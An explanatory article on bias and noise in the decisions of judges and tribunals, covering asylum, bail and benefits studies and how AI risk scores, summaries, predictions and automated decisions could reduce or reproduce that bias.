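# AI assistants and bias in the decisions of courts and tribunals

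## What is bias in adjudication, and how much of it do human decision-makers show?

In adjudication, a judge, tribunal member or agency official with legal authority decides an individual's case. The adjudicator may decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, how much an injured worker receives, or whether an asylum seeker may stay. AI assistants for adjudicators supply a prediction, recommendation, warning, summary or draft, while a human formally decides. The type with the longest record is the risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance of a future event such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Courts in the United States use scores such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise and draft, came into use later.

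One argument for AI assistants is that human adjudicators are biased and inconsistent, and that the software could make them less so. Researchers have been testing judges for bias and inconsistency since long before this software existed.

Much of the evidence comes from tribunals, which sit outside the ordinary courts and each decide disputes in a single field, such as benefits, tax or immigration. Tribunals are also often closer to the government than courts are. The US immigration courts are tribunals, despite their name. The attorney general appoints their judges, and the administration has removed some who granted asylum often, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. A president, by contrast, cannot dismiss a federal judge. Tribunals also decide many similar cases. US immigration judges completed more than 14,000 asylum cases in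 June 2026 alone, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), a report from TRAC, a nonpartisan data project. That volume makes tribunals an obvious market for software and lets statisticians see patterns that no single case would reveal.

### Bias, noise and disparity

Bias in adjudication is a systematic shift in decisions caused by something that should not legally matter. Suppose a hundred members of a benefits tribunal each read the same appeal from a man with a back injury, after the agency refused him a mobility payment. Fifty allow the appeal and fifty dismiss it. This variation is noise, because members decide like cases differently but in no consistent direction. Another hundred members then read the same file, except that the man speaks through an interpreter, which has no bearing on how far he can walk. Only thirty of them allow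 the appeal, and the drop from fifty to thirty is bias.

In practice, a tribunal decides each file once and has only its annual statistics to go on. These might show that appellants with interpreters win 35% of their cases and everyone else wins 50%. Such a difference in outcomes between groups is called a disparity. Bias may have caused it, but so may thinner medical evidence or a shortage of representatives who speak the right languages, and it is impossible to tell which from the two percentages alone.

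The distinction between noise and bias matters because a tool could fix one without fixing the other. A rule that forced all members of a tribunal to the same answer would remove the noise but might leave the bias, since a tribunal can be consistent in doubting people who use interpreters. Some differences between members could be described either way. A member who dismisses nearly every appeal leans consistently in one direction, but for appellants who are assigned a member at random, that severity is part of the variation between members. In what follows, differences in general severity between adjudicators therefore count as noise, and a tilt tied to an irrelevant feature of the case or the party counts as bias.

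### Three questions about any tool

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) sorts the research on AI in judicial decisions under three questions: how well the tool predicts what it is meant to predict, whether it predicts better than a judge working without it, and what happens to decisions when a judge uses it.

In their framework, *Y* is the event of interest, such as a new arrest. The tool predicts *Y* as a function *f*(*X*) of recorded facts *X*, such as age, charge and criminal history. The judge also sees *X*, along with information that is not in any database, *U* (their examples are remorse and a gang tattoo), and is exposed to ε, vivid cues that have little or no predictive value, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The human prediction is thus *g*(*X*, *U*, ε). A judge can predict better than the tool by using *U* well, or worse by reacting to ε or weighing *X*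 badly. The decision itself may depend on retribution or deterrence as well as on a prediction.

An answer to one of these questions therefore does not settle the others. A score may predict rearrest well above chance but no better than the judges it is meant to help, because they have information it lacks. It may outperform judges in a simulation but fail to improve their decisions in court, if they follow it when it is wrong and override it when it is right, or if they ignore it altogether. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare this to drug trials, in which early phases test whether a compound is safe, later ones compare it with current practice, and only the last measure its effect on patients at scale. A tool's accuracy is like early-phase evidence, so vendors who cite it alone have not shown that the tool makes decisions fairer.

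Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it arises only when a human and a tool work together. For example, a judge may follow a score despite other evidence in the file that should have counted against it.

Most of this research studies bail and parole, mainly with American data, because later events can be used to check those decisions. A defendant released on bail, for example, either appears in court or does not. No later event shows whether a tribunal was right to refuse asylum or a disability payment, so researchers have had to compare the decisions of different adjudicators, or the same adjudicator's decisions on different days.

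### The luck of the draw

A judge who grants 20% of asylum claims may be harsher than a colleague who grants 60%, or may see weaker claims. Random assignment removes the second explanation. If a clerk or a computer assigns cases without regard to their content, each judge gets roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, even in ways nobody recorded. Chance still makes caseloads differ, but less so as they grow. Over 400 cases, a judge who would grant half of all claims in the long run will grant between 45% and 55% about nineteen times in twenty. Differences between judges much larger than that come from the judges themselves.

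The gaps in US asylum decisions were far wider. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed decisions at every level of the system, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. Grant rates also varied widely among the officials who conduct the first asylum interviews, ranging from 0% to 68% for Chinese applicants in one regional office. Outcomes also varied with the judge's sex and previous career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

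These comparisons are valid only among judges whose cases come from the same pool. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* warns against comparing judges on different courts, where asylum seekers' nationalities and access to lawyers differ. Even within one court, some judges may handle a special docket, such as cases of people in detention. For that reason, Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, count the American asylum study among those in which judges may have faced different cases. They designed their own study of Switzerland to address this problem.

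The Swiss Federal Administrative Court hears appeals from people whom the migration office has refused. A program known inside the court as the "Bandlimat" picks three judges for each appeal and makes one of them chair, using only the language of the case, its urgency, the judges' mother tongues and their workloads. French-speaking applicants may come from countries whose applicants have weaker claims, so assigning cases by language could still give some judges weaker cases. Hangartner and colleagues therefore compared applicants from the same country of origin. They then checked whether assignment was unrelated to the strength of a case. Applicants with a lawyer or paralegal were 11 percentage points more likely to succeed, so representation was a fair sign of a strong case, but neither representation nor the other recorded features of a case predicted whether it went to lenient judges.

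Swiss panels publish no individual votes, so the researchers inferred each judge's leaning from the results of the many panels on which that judge sat. From 1,739 appeals filed in 2007, they estimated that the most lenient judge, deciding alone, would grant 34.7% of comparable appeals and the most restrictive 4.6%. Party affiliation explained a good part of this variation. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would grant 4.8% on average, and Social Democrats 20.3%. Deciding in panels of three reduced these differences but did not remove them, partly because the chair's view appeared to prevail in about 45% of cases whatever the other two judges preferred. At least 8.4% of appeals would have ended differently before another randomly drawn panel, which is a large share given that the court granted only about a fifth of these appeals.

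A judge's politics may not be a bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that some of the variation in bail and sentencing reflects a real choice between two errors, jailing people who would have done no harm or releasing people who go on to do it, and that judges may reasonably differ over which is worse. One could say something similar about asylum. But applicants don't choose their judge, and the law is supposed to be the same in every courtroom, so the variation is noise in the system whether or not the individual judges are biased.

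The problem also occurs outside asylum. Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, a reply published alongside the American study, compares asylum with disability benefits, where attempts at reform had already gone badly. Its subtitle calls the asylum findings déjà vu.

The American figures are now out of date. TRAC reports that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, and that only 43% of the 743 judges who decided cases that fiscal year had been in post before President Trump took office in 2025. Among 130 judges who stayed on the bench from 2021 to 2026, three-quarters now deny a larger share of claims than they did at the start. When judges deny nearly all claims, their denial rates can no longer differ by 80 points, so the kind of noise seen in Miami has to shrink. Smaller differences between judges are not evidence that their decisions have become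 more accurate, and the same caution applies to software sold mainly on its consistency.

### Sequence, hunger and stray numbers

A single judge may also treat the same claim differently depending on what happened just before it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this in 150,357 US asylum decisions by 357 judges. Each court assigned cases at random and judges took them in order of arrival, so the strength of one claim did not predict the strength of the next. A judge's previous decision should therefore not have predicted the next one.

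Across all cases, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous claim. Many judges decide almost all claims from a given country the same way, so the previous case can have little effect on them. Among the other judges, the effect grew to 3.3 points when the two cases fell on the same day and had reached the court by the same route. These judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant a claim after two grants in a row than after two refusals, and their average grant rate was 29%. The pattern was stronger among less experienced judges. The researchers favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, which is the mistaken belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. They cannot rule out a simpler contrast effect, in which a decent claim looks poor after an excellent one. They estimate that the effect changed the outcome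 of 1.6% of decisions in the subsample where it reached 3.3 points. For the people concerned, that meant the difference between deportation and safety, but the effect is a small source of arbitrariness compared with which judge heard the claim.

A much more famous study, published by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso in 2011, found that Israeli parole judges ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session, almost none just before a meal break, and about 65% again after it. This pattern is evidence of hunger or fatigue only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, and that such prisoners do worse at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for representation. In 2016 Glöckner used simulations to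 show that sensible time management could also account for much of the decline. If favourable rulings take longer to reach, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end every session with refusals. Chen and colleagues cite the parole study as a reason to control for time of day in their own analysis, and it supports little more than that. A 65-point swing caused by hunger would be far larger than the sequence effects in asylum decisions, and the data do not rule out the other explanations.

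Experiments avoid the problem of case order because the researcher decides what the judge sees. The largest group of experiments tests for anchoring, the tendency of a number, even an irrelevant one, to influence a later numerical judgment. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested this on German legal professionals in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, and Englich (2006) describes the set-up in *Blind or Biased?*. Judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told plainly that the figure was random. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave higher sentences.

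They may not have believed the statement. In a further experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same three or nine. Most of them (79%) said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but their sentences still moved towards it. In related studies using a rape case, a heckler's shout from the public seats and a journalist's leading question had similar effects on judges. Englich reports that experienced judges gave answers as skewed as those of novices, and differed only in being more certain of them.

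The same programme of research also provides direct evidence of noise. Experienced judges read identical papers, yet their decisions ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison in the shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found related distortions among more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months than in years. They awarded more compensation after learning of a legal cap on damages, although a cap only sets a maximum. Their sentences also varied with the order in which they saw the criminal cases. The researchers attribute these effects to judges forming a view of what an injury or a crime is worth on the spot, from whatever information is at hand, rather than drawing on a settled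 one.

All of these cases were hypothetical. Files from real courts do show judges following prosecutors' requests closely, but a real request contains information about the case, so some of that deference may be sound. The experiments establish that irrelevant numbers can influence trained judges' decisions, but how many months they add to real sentences is much less certain. The finding is a concern for the design of AI assistants because a risk score or a suggested award is also a number the judge sees before deciding.

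### Race and bail in New York

The most careful estimate of racial bias in judges' decisions comes from bail hearings in New York City. The only legal aim of bail judges there is to release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates how much of this disparity would remain between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

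The raw racial gap in judges' release decisions is not a reliable measure of bias, because it may partly reflect differences in risk. Adjusting for criminal record and type of charge does not solve this problem, and it can hide discrimination, because heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may have contributed to those records. Researchers also cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which they call the selective labels problem.

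Invented numbers can show how to compare a judge's treatment of white and Black defendants who pose the same risk. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 white defendants, and 16 of those 80 then miss court or are arrested again. Suppose also that 25 of the 100 would have done so if the judge had released them all. The judge then released 16 of the 25 who would misbehave, or 64%, and 64 of the 75 who would not, or about 85%. The same calculation gives two percentages for Black defendants. If either is lower than the matching figure for white defendants, the judge released Black defendants less often than white defendants who posed the same risk. Court records show how many defendants were released and how many of those misbehaved, but not how many would have misbehaved if all had been released.

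Random assignment of cases makes it possible to estimate the misconduct rate among all defendants of each race. If a judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's white defendants would match the rate for white defendants in general, and the same would be true for Black defendants. New York had no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from its more lenient judges to the point of full release. This extrapolation is the weakest part of the method, though the main result held up under several methods of extrapolation.

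By the researchers' most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap, or 62%, came from judges releasing white and Black defendants of equal risk at different rates. About 87% of the judges showed such a difference. Adjusting for criminal record and charge in the usual way would have lowered the estimate to 3.5 points and missed part of the disparity. A further model pointed to both prejudice or false stereotypes and the use of race as a rough guide to risk, which is discrimination even when the group average behind it is accurate.

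The 62% is the part of the gap that arises at the bail hearing, where a change in the judge's decision could remove it. This figure does not establish that the judges broke the law. Arnold and colleagues say that a gap between equally risky groups would probably be necessary to win a discrimination case of this type in the United States, but perhaps not sufficient. The remaining 38% is not necessarily fair, because it reflects differences in measured misconduct that may be partly due to policing, housing or work. The same calculation can be applied to any decision rule, including software.

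Bail judges also make mistakes that have no evident connection with race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program to predict misconduct and used it to evaluate judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as readily as those at 48%. Stricter judges jailed more defendants at every level of risk instead of concentrating their extra detentions on the most dangerous. The errors were related to the current charge, as judges tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and jail low-risk people facing serious ones. In 2024, Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims and estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct.

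## How would an AI assistant prevent bias in a hearing?

Proposals for AI in hearings would use it at different points in a case. It could summarise the papers before the hearing, give the adjudicator a prediction or an opinion before the decision, check the draft reasons, or compare the adjudicator's results with those of colleagues. The most ambitious proposal would let a machine decide small disputes, with an appeal to a human. Each of these might reduce bias in some ways and fail in others, which can be illustrated with the appeal of the man with the back injury, who speaks through an interpreter and wants a mobility payment.

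Many of the proposals come from people who are mainly worried about delay. *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026), by a working group of the Administrative Justice Council, the oversight body for UK tribunals, recommends AI to save time and make decisions more consistent. The group consulted judges, staff and representatives but no appellants. It did not review case outcomes, so it has no evidence on whether AI would make them fairer. The group also warns that old case data contain systemic bias.

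In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a former British justice secretary who has also sat as a part-time criminal judge, finds it plausible that software would apply the law more consistently than people do. His evidence ranges from strong, such as the gap between asylum judges in Miami, to weak, such as the Israeli parole study. He also describes four ways AI could introduce bias: its training data, programmers' translation of law into code, deliberate manipulation, and the way judges respond to it.

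### One summary for the whole panel

The papers for a hearing, known as the bundle, can be long and badly organised. The Administrative Justice Council suggests that language models could summarise them, build timelines and highlight key evidence and inconsistencies. Judges would have to verify the summaries, which would be labelled as AI-generated. The courts service in England and Wales is already piloting document summaries.

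The Council wants summaries because they save reading time, but they could also reduce bias. Suppose a physiotherapist writes, in a letter on page 180, that the man cannot walk more than fifty metres. A member who skims the file may miss the letter, and members may be more likely to skim when the papers are poorly translated. A summary that mentions the letter brings it to the attention of everyone on the panel, including members who skim the file.

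However, all the members then depend on the same summary. If each of three members has a 20% chance of missing the letter, and they read independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they rely instead on a summary that omits the letter 5% of the time, each member is less likely to miss it, but the whole panel will miss it about six times as often. No member will then be able to point out the omission. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, warns that AI can produce inaccurate but convincing output.

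Omissions from a summary create bias if they affect some appellants more than others. Software has more trouble with handwriting and poor scans than with a consultant's typed report, which is why the Council wants humans to check low-quality scans. Members could guard against this by reading the bundle before the summary, but then the summary would save them no time.

### A prediction before the decision

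No later event can show whether a benefits tribunal decided an appeal correctly, so any prediction shown to its members would have to be about the decision itself. For example, the assistant might tell them that members allow 60% of appeals like this one.

Daniel Chen, an economist and lawyer who co-wrote the study of sequence effects in asylum cases, has proposed using predictions of this type, and discussed in an interview with The Verge (2019) how they could nudge judges towards fairer sentences. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) collects evidence of the influences he wants to counteract. US asylum judges were 3.7 percentage points more likely to grant a claim the day after a win for the local American football team, though the effect almost disappeared when the applicant had a lawyer. Defendants in New Orleans who shared a first initial with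 the judge received sentences 8% longer. Anyone who tests enough irrelevant factors will find some that seem to matter by chance, so small effects like these need confirming on other data.

Chen separates the facts that should affect a decision, *X*, from those that should not, *W*, such as whether the judge's football team won. A prediction calculated only from *X* is the same whether the team won or lost, so the judge can use it as a fixed point of comparison. Bias should fall if the judge moves towards the prediction when *W* would otherwise have changed the decision.

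One problem, which Chen himself identifies, is that past judges did react to *W*, so the model that predicts their decisions most accurately will include it. When a vendor advertises that a tool predicts judges accurately, that accuracy may come from reproducing the judges' prejudices. Even a prediction free of *W* would influence the judge in every case, including the ones where it is wrong. Loaded dice could shift lawyers' sentences in the German experiments, and a percentage from an official system will carry more authority than dice. If the man's appeal depends on something that no database records, the prediction will pull the member away from the right answer.

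One way to avoid this problem is to intervene only where bias is most likely. In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen suggests that the cases a model predicts poorly may be those where the facts do not strongly dispose the judge either way, a state he calls judicial "indifference". Irrelevant influences are most likely to affect the decision in that state, so a tool could warn only in those cases. But a case may also be hard to predict because the judge is paying close attention to unrecorded facts. In Chen's asylum data, judges with middling grant rates, whose decisions were the hardest to predict, held more hearing sessions per case than judges who rarely granted asylum, which seems more consistent with care than with indifference.

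### A second opinion

A language model can give reasons for its answer, unlike a tool that produces only a percentage. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *What a Difference a Year Makes* (2025), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, asked whether people want judges to put the facts of a case to an AI tool, or a range of tools, to see what the answer should be. The alternative, he said, was a human judge whose idiosyncrasies nobody can predict and only the Court of Appeal can correct. He did not endorse either option.

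A tribunal member can compare their view of an appeal with the output of an AI model, which is not exposed to the appellant's hesitation in the witness chair or to the five other appeals the member heard that morning. If the model would allow the appeal and the member is inclined to dismiss it, the disagreement gives the member a reason to look again. Using several models would also show how much the answer depends on the choice of model.

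However, somebody has to give the model the facts. The member may have decided that the appellant was exaggerating, when in fact he was pausing for the interpreter. If the member types in that the appellant's account was unreliable, almost any model will answer that the appeal should fail, and the member will become more confident in a biased finding. Giving the model the transcript and the bundle would avoid this, but the model would then have to assess the appellant's credibility itself, with whatever biases it has. Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because developers train them on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistakes.

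Members may anchor on the model's opinion if they read it first, or dismiss it if they read it last. Buckland worries about both "intransigent judges" and unwavering deference. Asking members to write down a provisional view before they see the opinion would at least leave a record of how often it changed their minds.

### Checking the draft

Once the member has drafted reasons, software could check them for loaded language and gaps. The Administrative Justice Council has suggested similar tools, which would flag relevant precedents and procedural rules to judges in routine, low-risk matters. A draft checker might mark a sentence that calls the man evasive without identifying the evasive answer, or flag that the draft never mentions the physiotherapist's letter. The member would then have to find a reason or reconsider, which might remove a conclusion based only on an impression.

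Checking the written reasons can work only if the bias shows in them, and often it will not. Most of the junior lawyers in the dice experiment thought the number was irrelevant, so they would be unlikely to have mentioned it in a judgment. A tribunal member who doubts people with interpreters can usually find a respectable ground for each refusal, since most long files contain some inconsistency. The checker would help that member defend the refusals better, which would make the bias harder to detect for an appeal court that sees mainly the written reasons.

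Checking for overlooked evidence therefore seems more promising than checking the wording. A member who had overlooked the physiotherapist's letter may change the result after considering it, but replacing "evasive" with "inconsistent" leaves the result the same.

### Comparing members with their colleagues

A monitor compares decisions with those in similar cases and warns when they are inconsistent. It could warn the member, who might reconsider, or a senior judge, who might offer training. Buckland (2025), in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, gives the example of parking fines. If one demographic group contests its fines more successfully than another, software could flag the pattern for people to investigate.

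A monitor can rarely detect bias from a single decision. If 60% of similar appeals succeed, a refusal is not unusual, so the monitor needs a run of decisions. Suppose one member has allowed 14 of the last 40 such appeals. At the usual rate, the member would have allowed 24. Fair members' results would vary around that figure by chance, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.1 appeals, so this member is about 3.2 standard deviations below it. A member who allowed 60% of these appeals in the long run would allow 14 or fewer in about one in 800 runs of 40.

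Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result for any one member picked in advance, although a tribunal of 200 fair members has about a one-in-five chance of including somebody this low. Ruling out luck does not establish bias. The member may sit in a town where few appellants have representatives, or may take the cases with conflicting medical evidence, and a tool that matches appeals by benefit and diagnosis would miss both. The member may also be severe with everyone, which is noise rather than bias. The figure also does not prove that any of the 26 refusals was wrong. The member may be applying the legal test correctly while colleagues are too generous, and the only way to find out is to read the files.

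To catch problems early, a tribunal might flag any member whose number of allowed appeals is more than two standard deviations from the expected number. If each member heard 40 appeals, about 3.5% of fair members would be flagged by chance, or about seven in a tribunal of 200. With much larger caseloads, the share approaches 4.6%, or about nine members. The same threshold would also miss many members who are unusually severe. A member whose long-run rate is 50% instead of 60% would have to allow 17 or fewer of 40 appeals to be flagged, which would happen only about one time in five.

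The overall rate can also hide a bias. A member might allow 16 of 20 appeals from people who don't use an interpreter and 8 of 20 from people who do. The total, 24 of 40, is exactly the expected number. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare groups within each member's caseload, where the numbers are smaller and chance has a larger effect.

No threshold can reveal a bias that all members share, because the benchmark contains the same bias. Suppose that people who use interpreters deserve to win 60% of their appeals but every member allows only 40%. The tool would use 40% as its benchmark and would not flag that rate. If a new member then decided 40 of these appeals correctly and allowed 24, the tool would flag that member as too lenient, because 24 is 2.6 standard deviations above the 16 implied by the benchmark.

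Chen has suggested another warning sign, which is that a judge's decisions are highly predictable before the hearing. He worries that such a judge, whether strict or lenient, may be making snap judgments. Knowing only the judge, the applicant's nationality and the date the case opened, a model predicted US asylum decisions with 78% accuracy. Using all the information recorded by the end of the case raised this to 82%. Judges granted about 35% of claims, so guessing refusal every time would have been right about 65% of the time. Chen accepts that conditions in some countries, such as a war, may rightly settle most claims, but says that those conditions should affect all judges' decisions, and some judges were far more predictable than others.

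Feedback of this type works only if it changes the judge's later decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary* describes Chen's proposal to train judges in data analysis and in the unconscious influences on their decisions. He cites a study that found less racial bias among professional basketball referees who were aware of the problem. Referees can check their calls against the video, but a tribunal member who learns that colleagues allow more appeals has no such check. The member may respond by allowing a few more, whether or not they are the right ones. That would reduce noise by bringing the member closer to the average, but the member would also adopt any bias in that average.

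### What statistics found in Canadian refugee decisions

A monitor's designers must also decide how to measure unfairness, and different measures can give conflicting results. In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) applied three common methods to 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. They compared success rates across years, cities, judges and types of claimant. They also used an algorithm to sort the decisions into two groups by the similarity of their language. Finally, they trained models to predict the outcome and looked at which facts the predictions relied on.

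| Feature of the case | Comparing success rates | Sorting by language | Predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of decision | Difference found | None found | Difference found |
| City of hearing | Difference found | None found | None found |
| Claimant's characteristics | Difference found | Country of origin only | None found |
| Judge | Difference found | Difference found | None found |

Judges' grant rates ranged from 0% to 100%, though the highest rates may come from judges with few cases. Among the 25 judges with the most decisions, rates ranged from 0% to 45%. Success rates rose from 2.5% in 2000 to 40.1% in 2012. LGBTQ claimants won 12.2% of the time, compared with an average of 26.3%. Yet sex, age and sexual orientation contributed little to the predictions. Matters such as the hearing date and procedure contributed most, and much more than the legal reasons for a decision,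 including the judge's view of the claimant's credibility.

Part of this conflict is to be expected, because the city may add little to a model that already uses the judge and the date, even if success rates differ widely between cities. But a tribunal that bought one of these tools would get a different account of its fairness depending on which method the vendor chose.

None of the methods could separate bias from lawful discretion, which is the harder problem. In a set of decisions by six judges, women, children and LGBTQ claimants appeared disproportionately before the strict judges, so the judges did not hear the same mix of cases. Comparing groups is also difficult because refugee law protects people who face persecution for their race, religion, nationality, politics or membership of a social group, so judges may be right to grant claims from one group more often than from another.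 Barale and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be assessed partly through the reasons for a decision, which their methods could not capture.

Their data included only published decisions, and their text analysis was simple by current standards. A modern language model could follow a judge's reasoning much better, but it still could not tell from the decision alone whether the same judge would have believed the same story from a different claimant.

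### A machine decides, and a human hears the appeal

Under the remaining proposal, an AI would make the first decision without a human. Vos said in 2023 that AI might at some stage take "very minor" decisions, provided that the parties knew a machine was deciding and could appeal to a human judge, as Montgomery (2023) reported in *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK*. He later suggested, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, that injured claimants might rather have an AI set their damages on established principles than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure.

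Vos also told an audience in Sydney in August 2026 that lawyers and judges must resist autonomous machine decisions unless the parties have given fully informed consent (Sinha, 2026, *UK judge says AI will decide cases*). Another English judge, Joanna Smith, thinks AI could be used in traffic and parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*). Buckland's first paper cited Estonia, where the justice ministry was exploring a "robot judge" for claims below €7,000, but according to *Robot Judges?* that system does not seem to have materialised.

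A single program applied to every claim would remove the differences between judges. It would not get tired, and if its designers gave it only the relevant facts, an irrelevant figure such as a legal cap on damages could not influence its awards. Any bias in its rules would affect everyone it judged, and appeals exist to correct that.

Vos said, in remarks that Legal Futures reported in *Vos*, that a judge presented with 1,000 machine decisions would inevitably approve them under pressure of time and money. A human signature on each decision would therefore be a poor substitute for an appeal, where the judge sees fewer cases and sees them because somebody has objected.

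But an appeal corrects only the errors that people challenge. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 claims, both among people with a legal adviser and among people without one. If six of the ten with advisers appeal, but only two of the ten without, and every appeal succeeds, four errors remain in the first group and eight in the second. The system as a whole then treats the groups unequally, even though the program treated them alike.

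Buckland's second paper describes an existing procedure in which much can depend on whether people respond. In England and Wales, a single magistrate decides minor criminal cases from the documents alone, including those of defendants who do not answer a posted notice within 21 days. More than 3.1 million cases entered the procedure between April 2019 and September 2023. Journalists found that prosecutors had used it against a pensioner with Alzheimer's disease over £3.34 owed to the vehicle licensing agency. Buckland blames the people operating the procedure rather than its automation, but a right to contest a decision gives little protection to someone who cannot understand the notice.

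His own proposals deal with part of this problem. Software should recognise when a case is beyond its competence, such as that of a drink-driver who was rushing a dangerously ill wife to hospital, and pass it to a person. Human judges should also review a random sample of all decisions, which would pick up errors affecting people who never appeal. The reviewers would need to decide each case before seeing the machine's answer, or automation bias could lead them to approve it.

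Buckland would also make machine decisions voluntary at first and compare the results with human decisions. This comparison would be unreliable, because people who choose a machine may have simpler claims, better advice or more confidence with computers. A tribunal could avoid this problem by asking who is willing to accept a machine decision, then randomly assigning those volunteers to a machine or a human.

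## Can a tool that learns from past cases avoid their bias?

Software that makes predictions about new cases has usually learned from old cases, which people decided. Risk scores show most clearly how bias in the old cases can carry over to new ones, because many of their predictions can be checked against later events.

Bias can enter at any step in building and using a risk score. A developer chooses an event to predict, such as a new arrest, and collects the records of past defendants. The developer then picks the facts the score will use and calculates how much weight to give each. Finally, somebody has to decide how high a new defendant's score must be before the court treats the defendant as high risk.

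The calculation is usually simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare today's American tools to the LSI-R, a scale from the 1990s based on research in clinical psychology and criminology. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts with whole-number weights. COMPAS, whose owner publishes little about how it works, also appears to be close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one tool in use that relied on more complex machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

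### How accurate the scores are

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of a risk score. If police rearrest 5% of defendants, a tool that labels everybody low risk is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

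A 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A 2022 review of sentencing tools found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. A score with an AUC of 0.70 is useful but leaves a lot of room for error. If we pair a person who reoffended with one who did not, the score ranks the wrong person as higher risk in three pairs out of ten.

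The evidence is also mixed on whether the scores predict reoffending better than people do. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that members of the public were as accurate as statistical algorithms. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms did better than people in three other datasets, and their lead was especially large when participants were no longer told after each case whether they had been right. Bail judges don't get such immediate feedback, so the later results are probably the better guide.

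### What the score predicts

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but developers only have records of who was arrested or convicted. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods offend again. If police catch half of these people in one neighbourhood and three-quarters in the other, the rearrest rates are 20% and 30%. A score trained on arrests will rate defendants from the second neighbourhood as one and a half times as risky. A validation study would not reveal the mistake, because it would check the score against the same arrest records.

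Missed court dates are a safer outcome to predict because the court itself records them and they depend less on where police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that use them.

The choice of outcome also affects the debate over whether fairness adjustments make scores less accurate. Critics say they do, and that courts therefore release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that if arrest records are biased, a score that departs from them may be no worse at predicting crime. They are right that the measured loss of accuracy could be too high, but they have not established that a fairer score predicts crime better because, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes.

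Their other main claim is that common models amplify racial bias. In the COMPAS scores they studied, Black defendants were about 2.1 times as likely as others to be in the high-risk half of the scale. In the predictions of a standard model trained on those scores, the ratio rose to about 2.7. However, that model learned to reproduce COMPAS's labels, so the test does not show that COMPAS exaggerated the disparities in arrest records.

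Tools for tribunals would have to learn from past decisions, and they could exaggerate any bias in them. If members refused 60% of appeals from people with a certain kind of claim, a tool that gives the most likely answer would predict refusal for every such appeal. Imitating past decisions can still be useful. In the New York bail data, a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better at preventing misconduct than the judges themselves, presumably because it left out their inconsistencies. But it would have kept any bias that most of the judges shared.

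### The outcomes nobody sees

Past judges also determined which outcomes a developer can learn from, because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. This selective labels problem can distort a tool's scores as well as studies of judges.

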